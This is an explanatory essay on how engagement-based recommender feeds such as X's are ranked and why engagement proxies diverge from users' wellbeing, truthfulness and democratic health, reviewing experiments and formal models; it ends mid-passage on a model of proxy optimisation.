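# The gap between what recommender systems measure and what users value: happiness, truthfulness and democratic health

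## How a feed is ranked and what it measures

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from far more material than anyone could look through. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists news, music, shopping and advertising among its uses. The most familiar example is probably the social media feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos on Instagram, YouTube or X. Many platforms began by showing the newest posts first, or with some other rule, and later changed. Instagram and Twitter (now X) did so in 2016, and Reddit in 2021. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

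Engagement means any recorded action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or spending time watching. Engagement-based ranking puts the items each user seems most likely to act on at the top of the feed. Platforms have an enormous record of these actions, but nobody has a comparable record of whether using the feed made people happier, whether the beliefs they formed were true, or whether their democracy works better as a result. How well engagement can stand in for these outcomes depends partly on how the feed is made.

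### One request, step by step

X is the best example because it published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and more in 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. When a user opened the feed, the system first gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from accounts the user didn't follow. A small model that needed little computing power then reduced the number of candidates.

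Next, a neural network used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement to score each candidate post. It estimated each of the probabilities that the user would reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, play the video or give negative feedback.

The third step turns that row into one number. The formula that does this is the value function (Meta's engineers say "value model"), and in its simplest form it multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

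score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. Sorting the candidates from highest score to lowest gives roughly the feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, describes about sixty predictions per post, followed by a series of adjustments to the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. A post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, using the extras to replace any that a later visibility check removes. X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

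Other platforms use the same basic design. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a system that retrieves candidates, predicts the chance of a long look at each post and of a like, comment or share, combines the predictions using weights, and then applies some business rules. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the late stage of Instagram's ranking scores a few hundred candidates per request in this way, but its formula also multiplies some groups of terms, so the plain sum is a simplification there.

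### What the weights decide

Suppose two posts compete for the top place. All the figures are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 3% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first, but when a reply counts ten times as much as a like, post B does. The posts tie at 0.135 when the reply weight is 3.5, and B leads above that. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same throughout. I think most engineers would agree that Li and Gao are right to distinguish predicting what a user will do, which is forecasting, from setting what each action is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. By setting the weights, the platform decides whether the feed is meant to encourage approval, conversation or argument.

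Real weights change considerably. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5, which makes the ratio 10 to 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had already warned that platforms change these numbers often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's close reading of the public code, puts the like weight at 0.708 in a later release and reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −47.52 by late September.

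X gives a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. JOPR explains that the report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports, so people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. It adds that reports are so rare that only a very large weight lets them affect the ranking at all. If the chance of a report were one in ten thousand (again an invented figure), the penalty would be 0.0234, about what a 4.7% chance of a like adds. Judging what the platform values from its weights therefore also requires knowing how common each action is.

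Because the terms are added together, every action trades against every other at a fixed rate, so a high enough chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. The predictions also reflect the viewer's habits. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the viewer's past rate of liking. For someone who likes nearly everything, the like term therefore has more influence across the whole feed, whatever the posts are.

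Instagram's engineers tune the weights with live experiments rather than by debating what a like is worth. They judge the results by a few "north-star" metrics, the figures the company most wants to raise. The judgement about what to value is therefore made when those metrics are chosen.

### Six kinds of metric, four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues reported on a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute. Much of their report relies on what the participants said, but its vocabulary is the clearest available. They sort what platforms measure into six kinds.

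| Kind of metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users choose to come back | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, reply, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, the same for every viewer, where more is clearly better or clearly worse | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
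| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, mood or attitudes | Satisfaction with the platform, wellbeing |
| User control | A setting that changes later feeds | Block, mute, "see less like this" |

A like and a "see less like this" are both taps on a button, but only the like counts as engagement, because other users can see it and it does not directly control what the feed shows. Surveys have an advantage over both because a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement.

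A value function scores one item for one user, so it needs a figure for each item. Engagement, quality metrics, item-level surveys and controls can supply that figure, often through a model that predicts it. Retention and user-level surveys measure a person over days or months, and it is hard to tell which posts during that time contributed to the result. Happiness and political attitudes are also measured at the level of the person, which is a large part of why they are difficult to use for ranking.

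The workshop paper also distinguishes four kinds of objective that people may mean when they say a platform "maximises" something. If a team proposes raising the weight on replies, the predicted reply is a value function objective, meaning a term in the ranking formula. To decide whether to ship the change, the team runs an experiment, typically for one or two weeks, and looks at launch objectives, which are the differences in clicks, impressions or quality between users with the change and users without it. Over six to twelve months, the team may also be judged on a holdback objective, which compares ordinary users with a group from whom the platform has withheld the new features. Topline objectives are overall figures for a team or the whole company, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A platform's ranking formula can therefore maximise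 engagement even if the company as a whole is pursuing something else.

A ranking change can reduce watch time at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. A team judging the change by that result would have dropped it, but by three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

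Platforms keep predicted engagement in the ranking formula because it serves their higher-level goals, such as retention, fairly well. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months those users' time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms told the workshop that retention also fell in their own long-running experiments. All these experiments used the full production ranking as the comparison, and that ranking also includes quality terms and other factors, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to predicted engagement. Finding the weights that serve retention best is harder still, because it would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it.

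### From star ratings to watch time

The first recommenders asked people to rate items. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* starts its history with GroupLens, which in the mid-1990s let readers of the Usenet discussion forums rate posts with a single keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early system used star ratings. But few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

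Until 2012 YouTube chose which videos to recommend by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to suggesting a television programme because many people had flicked past it. A later YouTube post describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but instead clicks on one video after another of somebody in a bedroom talking about it. The system counts each click as a success even though the video disappoints the fan. In March 2012 the company announced that time watched would become the leading signal, and views immediately dropped by 20%.

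The gains from the switch are less certain than the drop. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's later account for a long-run rise in retention, but that account gives no figure. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately, as one would expect from a system newly tuned to raise it. In the same piece, YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were "happier" and added that it meant more opportunities for revenue.

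The company later backed away from that equation. In a later post, YouTube acknowledged that not all watch time is equal and that people sometimes regret the videos they stayed up watching. It again began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It also trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone who did not answer, so most of the ratings were predictions.

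### Targets and proxies

A target is what one wants more of, such as wellbeing. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so a measurable quantity, called a proxy, takes its place. Early news recommenders used clicks on headlines as a proxy for value to the reader, and Partnership on AI describes clickbait as an example of the gap between the two. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" was another attempt to turn an idea into something countable.

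Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The law has formal versions as well as anecdotal support. A click may be a decent sign of interest when clicks don't affect ranking. Once YouTube ranked by clicks, uploaders had a reason to choose thumbnails just to draw them, and the company itself gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. After YouTube moved to watch time, some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others stretched theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire. People now seem to be optimising for replies too. Mick reports that X labels posts written to attract replies, so that predicted replies no longer add to their score, though he could not confirm that the last switch needed for this was on.

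Happiness, truthfulness and democratic health differ in whom they belong to. Happiness, or more broadly wellbeing (how well a person's life is going for them), belongs to the user. If a feed makes someone miserable, that person bears most of the harm and is the obvious person to ask about it.

False content can harm people other than the user who sees it. A false belief about an infectious disease, for example, may harm both the person who holds it and the people they infect. Asking users how satisfied they are is also an unreliable test of whether content is true. YouTube admits that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and for such content it lets human evaluators' assessments override the satisfaction signal.

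Democratic health is a condition of a whole public, including people who never open the app. Stray and colleagues count non-users among those whose values should matter in a recommender's design, and they warn that attending only to individual wellbeing may leave society worse off. Platforms choose their ranking weights through experiments that compare users who received a change with users who did not. Both groups live under the same government and vote in the same elections, so if a ranking change damages the public life they share, it harms both groups and the comparison does not detect the damage.

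## Does engagement show what people want?

Engagement is more likely to be a fair proxy for the user's own happiness than for truthfulness or democratic health, because the person who acts on a post is also the person the feed ought to serve. The usual defence of engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's behaviour shows what they want. The alternative is to ask people what they want, which gives their stated preferences. Economists have mostly trusted behaviour more, partly because answers may predict behaviour poorly and partly because respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear.

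For a social media feed, the argument needs three premises:

1. Acting on a post expresses a wish for more posts like it.
2. People choose in line with what they want on reflection.
3. Staying on a platform is a free choice among real alternatives.

If all three premises hold, a feed that raises engagement serves its users. A platform could rank by engagement just for profit, but anyone who claims this also benefits users is relying on something like these premises.

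### What happens without the ranking

The evidence for the argument is fairly strong. Users whom platforms move to a chronological feed spend less time there and return less often. Cunningham and colleagues cite other evidence for this besides the 2020 tests on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter started a long-running chronological group in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that its members saw about 38% fewer posts per day. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an academic experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement.

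If people disliked what engagement-based ranking chose for them, at least some of these experiments would probably have had the opposite result. A chronological feed doesn't clearly reduce abusive content either. The rate of posts that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher in its chronological group, although the ranked feed also benefited from Twitter's quality terms.

But a chronological feed is a weak baseline. It ignores everything a platform knows about a user except who they follow, so beating it shows only that some ranking is better than almost none. The argument holds only if, among ranked feeds, users also prefer the one that gets more engagement.

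### Likes, reposts and replies

A like and an angry reply both count as engagement, but only the like clearly shows that a user wants more. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, tested how much this matters on X. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked each of them about 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The values fall into four clusters: self-transcendence (which includes caring for others and protecting nature), conservation (which includes tradition, obeying rules and the security of society), openness to change, and self-enhancement.

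A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers used these labels to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, an effect they call amplification.

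The researchers used a rank correlation to compare how strongly each person held different values with how common those values were in their feed. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the posts of the accounts they followed, so people seem to follow accounts that share their values to some extent. The average correlation with what the algorithm amplified was −0.150. X's ranking favoured conservation values most and demoted self-transcendence. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had suggested that engagement may favour individualistic values, but the result on X was more mixed, since conservation is a collectivist cluster.

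The researchers then looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts therefore fit the first premise quite well. The figures for replies are close to zero for both parties, so knowing what somebody replied to reveals almost nothing about what they value. Some press coverage missed this distinction. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), disagreement draws more engagement than agreement, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts indicate the opposite.

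Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies create a feedback loop. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions they recorded, but X's published formula had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone argues with posts they object to, the system predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more of those, which leads to more arguing. This would happen to Democrats more often because, according to the researchers, most engagement on X goes to posts that express Republican values.

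This is plausible, but the evidence for the loop is thin. The study is observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The engagement figures come from 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the reply row of the table is based on only about 65. The result for Republicans is also fragile, since a replication found a slightly positive correlation between their values and what the algorithm amplified (0.037), while the correlation for Democrats was again clearly negative (−0.199).

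People may also want to see some posts that clash with their values. Somebody who cares deeply about tradition may enjoy arguing with people who don't, or may think it a duty to know what those people believe. Epstein seems to accept this. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he speculated that many people want to see a diverse set of posts, and he described a feed that only reflects its user's values as a frightening prospect.

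The data also predate changes at X. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly that the algorithm no longer favours replies in the way the study describes. He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) describes a July boost for people who follow each other, which is probably part of the same change.

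Bier gave no data, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In the code X published that August, a predicted reply still weighed ten times as much as a like. His account nevertheless supports the main criticism. X's staff had concluded that a reply often didn't mean "more like this", and responded by treating replies to friends differently from replies to strangers. The first premise can still hold if it is weakened to the claim that some actions, in some contexts, express a wish for more.

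### What people say they want to see

A user may want a post when they click on it but later wish the feed had shown them something else. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts approach the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Some economists model this conflict by giving each user two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Measuring how much what the two selves want differs in practice requires showing people the posts an algorithm picked and asking whether they wanted them.

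Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two ways of choosing tweets for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Both sets reflect whom the person follows, so a difference between them is harder to explain by the person's taste in accounts alone.

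The effects below are in standard deviations (sd), so each is relative to how much the chronological tweets ordinarily varied on the same measure. Positive numbers mean the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

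The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 sd. After reading its selection, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17 sd) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 sd). They felt a little sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier (+0.12 sd).

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the second premise. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so engagement and what people prefer on reflection do not conflict across the whole feed. The preference is tiny, though, given how much more time people spend on the ranked feed. The premise fails for political tweets. The algorithm picked angrier ones, and people said they would rather have had the newest tweets.

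The researchers next took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the ten highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier than Twitter's selection and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. The result counts somewhat against an objection that a defender of revealed preference could raise, that people want to look as if they dislike political anger, even in a survey.

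But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. If people had answered only to look good, they would presumably have rejected those attacks too. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based one.

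Asking people what they want solves one problem, but it may also lead them to see more from their own political side. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. People seem to favour their own political party even on reflection, though. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other party, hostile content fell sharply and the new feed no longer showed people more from their own side.

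There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general (53% were under 35, against 33% in a national election survey) and more likely to be Democrats. The new feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants also read the tweets one by one and filled out a questionnaire after each, which is not how people normally use Twitter. Still, they answered questions about the same tweets that the algorithm ranked, so the study tests the second premise more directly than a comparison of feeds with people's general values would.

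### Wanting to stay and wishing it gone

The third premise concerns the platform as a whole. Economists ordinarily conclude that a product makes people better off if they keep using it when they could drop it at any time. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference fails when a popular product makes life worse for people who don't use it. They call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

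An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a month is worth $100 to a student if nobody on campus uses a certain app. If everyone else uses it and she doesn't, she misses invitations and jokes, and the month is worth $30. If she uses it too, the month is worth $80. She would pay up to $20 to have the app disappear for everyone, but she would want at least $50 to quit alone, which could be mistaken for proof that she benefits from it.

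Bursztyn and colleagues measured both quantities with more than 1,000 US college students and reported the results in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They first asked how much money each student would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that a dollar amount would later be drawn at random and a real offer made only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. They then asked what students would pay, or would need to receive, if all participating students at their university, themselves included, switched it off.

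| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on access when everyone else kept using the platform. When the question was about the whole campus, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason people gave for using a platform they wished did not exist, cited by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. As a check, the researchers asked about Maps, which has no social side, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

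The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average is only $6 and slightly under half of users put a negative value on the platform. But when the researchers asked directly whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes and only 33% of TikTok users did, the reverse of the pattern in the dollar amounts. The researchers report that the two measures are highly correlated from person to person, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the dollar amounts as precise. The participants were also all students, who probably have more reason than most people to fear being left out.

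The experiment undermines the inference that if people stay on a platform, they are better off for it. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is at fault, since students might feel the same pressure to join a platform with a chronological feed. The researchers still think their results strengthen the case for restricting algorithms and design features that worsen the fear of missing out.

What people post may also be a poor guide to what they want. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) sets out a model in which some users post a more popular opinion than the one they hold, to win approval. As more of them do this, their real opinion disappears from the platform, they see more posts they disagree with, and on intense topics they end up worse off than if everyone had posted honestly.

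### Retention as a correction

The best defence of engagement as a measure of what people want relies on retention rather than individual clicks and replies. On this view, people may click on things they regret, but if a feed keeps disappointing them, they will eventually use it less, and a company that watches retention will notice and correct the ranking. Several authors with long experience of large platforms argued similarly in Lawfare that companies that want their platforms to last have to care about more than engagement.

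A Facebook experiment supports this. The company randomly assigned some users to a feed without some of its usual quality terms, most importantly those that demoted clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. A likely explanation is that clickbait attracts clicks until people learn that the links aren't worth opening.

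YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos, which reduced watch time at first but increased it later. In both cases, the feed that scored better in the short run turned out worse by the company's own standard.

Both results could be better documented. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year Facebook figure from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the drop was. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Both tests also tracked activity or watch time, which are close to retention but don't count who returns. Even so, they are good evidence that judging by longer-term results removes some bad engagement. Several workshop participants believed that many kinds of quality metric raise retention in the long run.

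It is less clear how much else retention testing removes. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms choose their algorithms partly by testing what brings users back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support. Readers felt more of every emotion, and anger increased the most. Any retention testing Twitter had done by 2023 had not removed a kind of political tweet that users said they didn't want.

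Optimizing for retention can correct only the faults that make people leave. Users soon notice when clickbait headlines lead nowhere, but a viewer who enjoys a flat-Earth video has no reason to stop watching. Platforms usually measure retention by comparing two groups of users on the same platform, so both groups face much the same social pressure to use it. A student who would pay to have TikTok gone from campus but still opens it every day counts as retained.

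Engagement figures leave out people who never joined a platform. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, 83% of the students who did not use TikTok and 56% of those who did not use Instagram were willing to pay for the whole campus to stop using that platform for four weeks.

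## What happens when a proxy is maximised

Even a platform that cared only about making its users better off, and not about revenue, couldn't observe how much good a session does them. It could record how long they stay, and might reasonably take longer sessions as a sign that they are getting more out of the feed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform mathematically and compares it to a party host who notices that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

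The model leaves out the profit motive, which critics of engagement-based ranking often blame, so whatever goes wrong in the model must come from the choice of proxy.

### A platform that sees only session length

Each user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app after weighing what a whole visit will probably be worth, allowing for any time the user is likely to waste. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

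Four quantities describe the user and the feed:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self and carries the user on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

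A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. It has a 1 − q chance of being done after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These items are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs W, because the user could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases together gives:

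expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Both formulas apply only if the user opens the app. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user doesn't open it, and utility and length are both zero.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the platform tries content that is increasingly hard to stop watching. These figures and the others used below to illustrate the model are invented.

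| p | Items the user wanted | Items watched on impulse | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Sessions become three times as long while the user's utility falls from 4 to zero. The platform sees only the session lengths, so every change looks like an improvement. If p rises above 0.8, a visit is no longer worth it and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the figures, when p is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users.

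A different feed can produce sessions of the same average length and be much better for the user. If p = 0 and q = 0.8, the average session is again 5 items, but the user wanted all of them and the utility is 10, compared with 1 when p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. Even a full record of session lengths may not be enough to distinguish two feeds, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. A feed with p = 0.5 and q = 0.75 would produce the same distribution as the one with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, but its utility would be 7.

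The argument that retention corrects the faults of engagement is only partly true in this model. The platform can't make visits worse than useless without losing the user, but it can raise engagement until just before people quit, which leaves them no better off than if the platform didn't exist.

### When longer sessions are better

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a feed in which v rises with p. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, with W and q as before. Utility rises from 4 when p = 0 to a peak of 5 when p = 0.5 and sessions last 3 items. It then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.88, when sessions last roughly 9.5 items. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher utility only until sessions reach 3 items, and session lengths alone don't show where that peak is.

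Engagement can also be misleading when the impulsive self plays no part. A user who wants to fix a tap may need one short video, but would choose to watch for longer if the feed offered a long series instead. In the formulas, a feed with v = 3 and q = 0.5 gives 2 items and a utility of 4, while one with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 gives 5 items and a utility of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than the best one only if it is more moreish or takes longer to satisfy the user with items of lower value.

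This leads to a condition under which maximising engagement is fairly safe: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α and v always stays within β of some central value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (length of the session that is best for the user) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Suppose α and β are both 0.1, v₀ is 3, and the best session lasts 2 items and gives a utility of 4. Maximising engagement then reduces the user's utility by at most about 0.74. Kleinberg and colleagues compare feeds like this to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

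They don't claim to know whether real feeds are closer to salad or to chips. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to think they are closer to chips. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. This is plausible, but it comes from a position paper without new data, and the survey evidence on whether people want what engagement-based ranking shows them is mixed.

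### Which data would tell the feeds apart

The model rests on several strong assumptions. Every item is an independent draw from the same pool, so the feed doesn't improve or get worse during a session. The user's tastes never change. The user also correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, which is why utility never falls below zero. People who underestimate how long they will scroll could keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off. The utility figures also exclude the impulsive self's pleasure, so anyone who thinks mindless fun has some value will find them too low. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which the reflective self tires of the feed gradually, and users behaved in much the same way.

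W may also depend on what other people do. In a product market trap, W is low because everyone else is on the app, so a positive utility is weak evidence that users are better off than they would be if nobody had the app.

Platforms can recover some of the information missing from session length by using other data. The simplest approach is to ask users how long they meant to stay. In the two feeds that both average 5 items, users would report wanting 2 items in one and 5 in the other. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the time users regret the new objective, since a platform can reduce it to zero by driving everybody away.

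Surveys after a session can help even if few people answer them, as long as the platform compares long sessions with short ones. If satisfaction rises with session length and then drops, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the model's formulas give an average utility of about 2.2 for sessions of 3 items, which declines for longer sessions and is negative from 9 items on. With p = 0 and q = 0.8, a session of 9 items has a utility of 18, because the user wanted every item.

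A platform can also count how many people visit. Suppose users differ in W, with v = 3 and q = 0.5 for everyone. When p = 0.5, anyone whose time elsewhere is worth less than 2 per item will visit. Raising p to 0.75 lowers that cutoff to 1.2, so everyone between 1.2 and 2 leaves, while the average session among those who remain rises from 3 items to 5. Retention is therefore more informative than it was with a single type of user, because users whose time is worth more elsewhere leave early enough to warn the platform.

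Design changes can also serve as tests. Suppose the platform makes one item in ten a suggested break, which takes as long as an item, has no value, and never tempts the impulsive self or satisfies the reflective one. In the moreish feed, sessions shorten from 5 items to 4.3 and utility rises from 1 to 1.7. In the other feed, sessions lengthen to about 5.6 items and utility drops from 10 to 9.4. The platform can therefore learn about its content from whether people leave straight after a break. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it raises p. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

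The number of videos a platform offers to watch next matters for a similar reason. More choices help the reflective self find something better, but each extra thumbnail may also tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. A platform that chooses the number by testing which gets the most engagement will therefore tend to offer more choices than are best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues found that there are exceptions, though, because a wary user who faces many temptations may also become quicker to leave.

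### Leaving out something people value

In the two-selves model, the platform measures one target poorly. A feed affects many things, and its ranking formula may leave some of them out entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the effects of such omissions in general terms.

The model represents the world as a list of attributes that people value, so utility goes up whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Because a resource is limited, the attributes cannot all rise at once. The designer gives the system an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing that objective until it is as close to the maximum as possible.

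If the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. An omitted attribute can't still be above its minimum, because the system could then lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a better score. The proxy doesn't have to penalise the omitted attribute for this to happen.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four. They model limited attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure. The starting point in the table is invented, but it follows their description of a chronological or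 random feed with high diversity and wellbeing.

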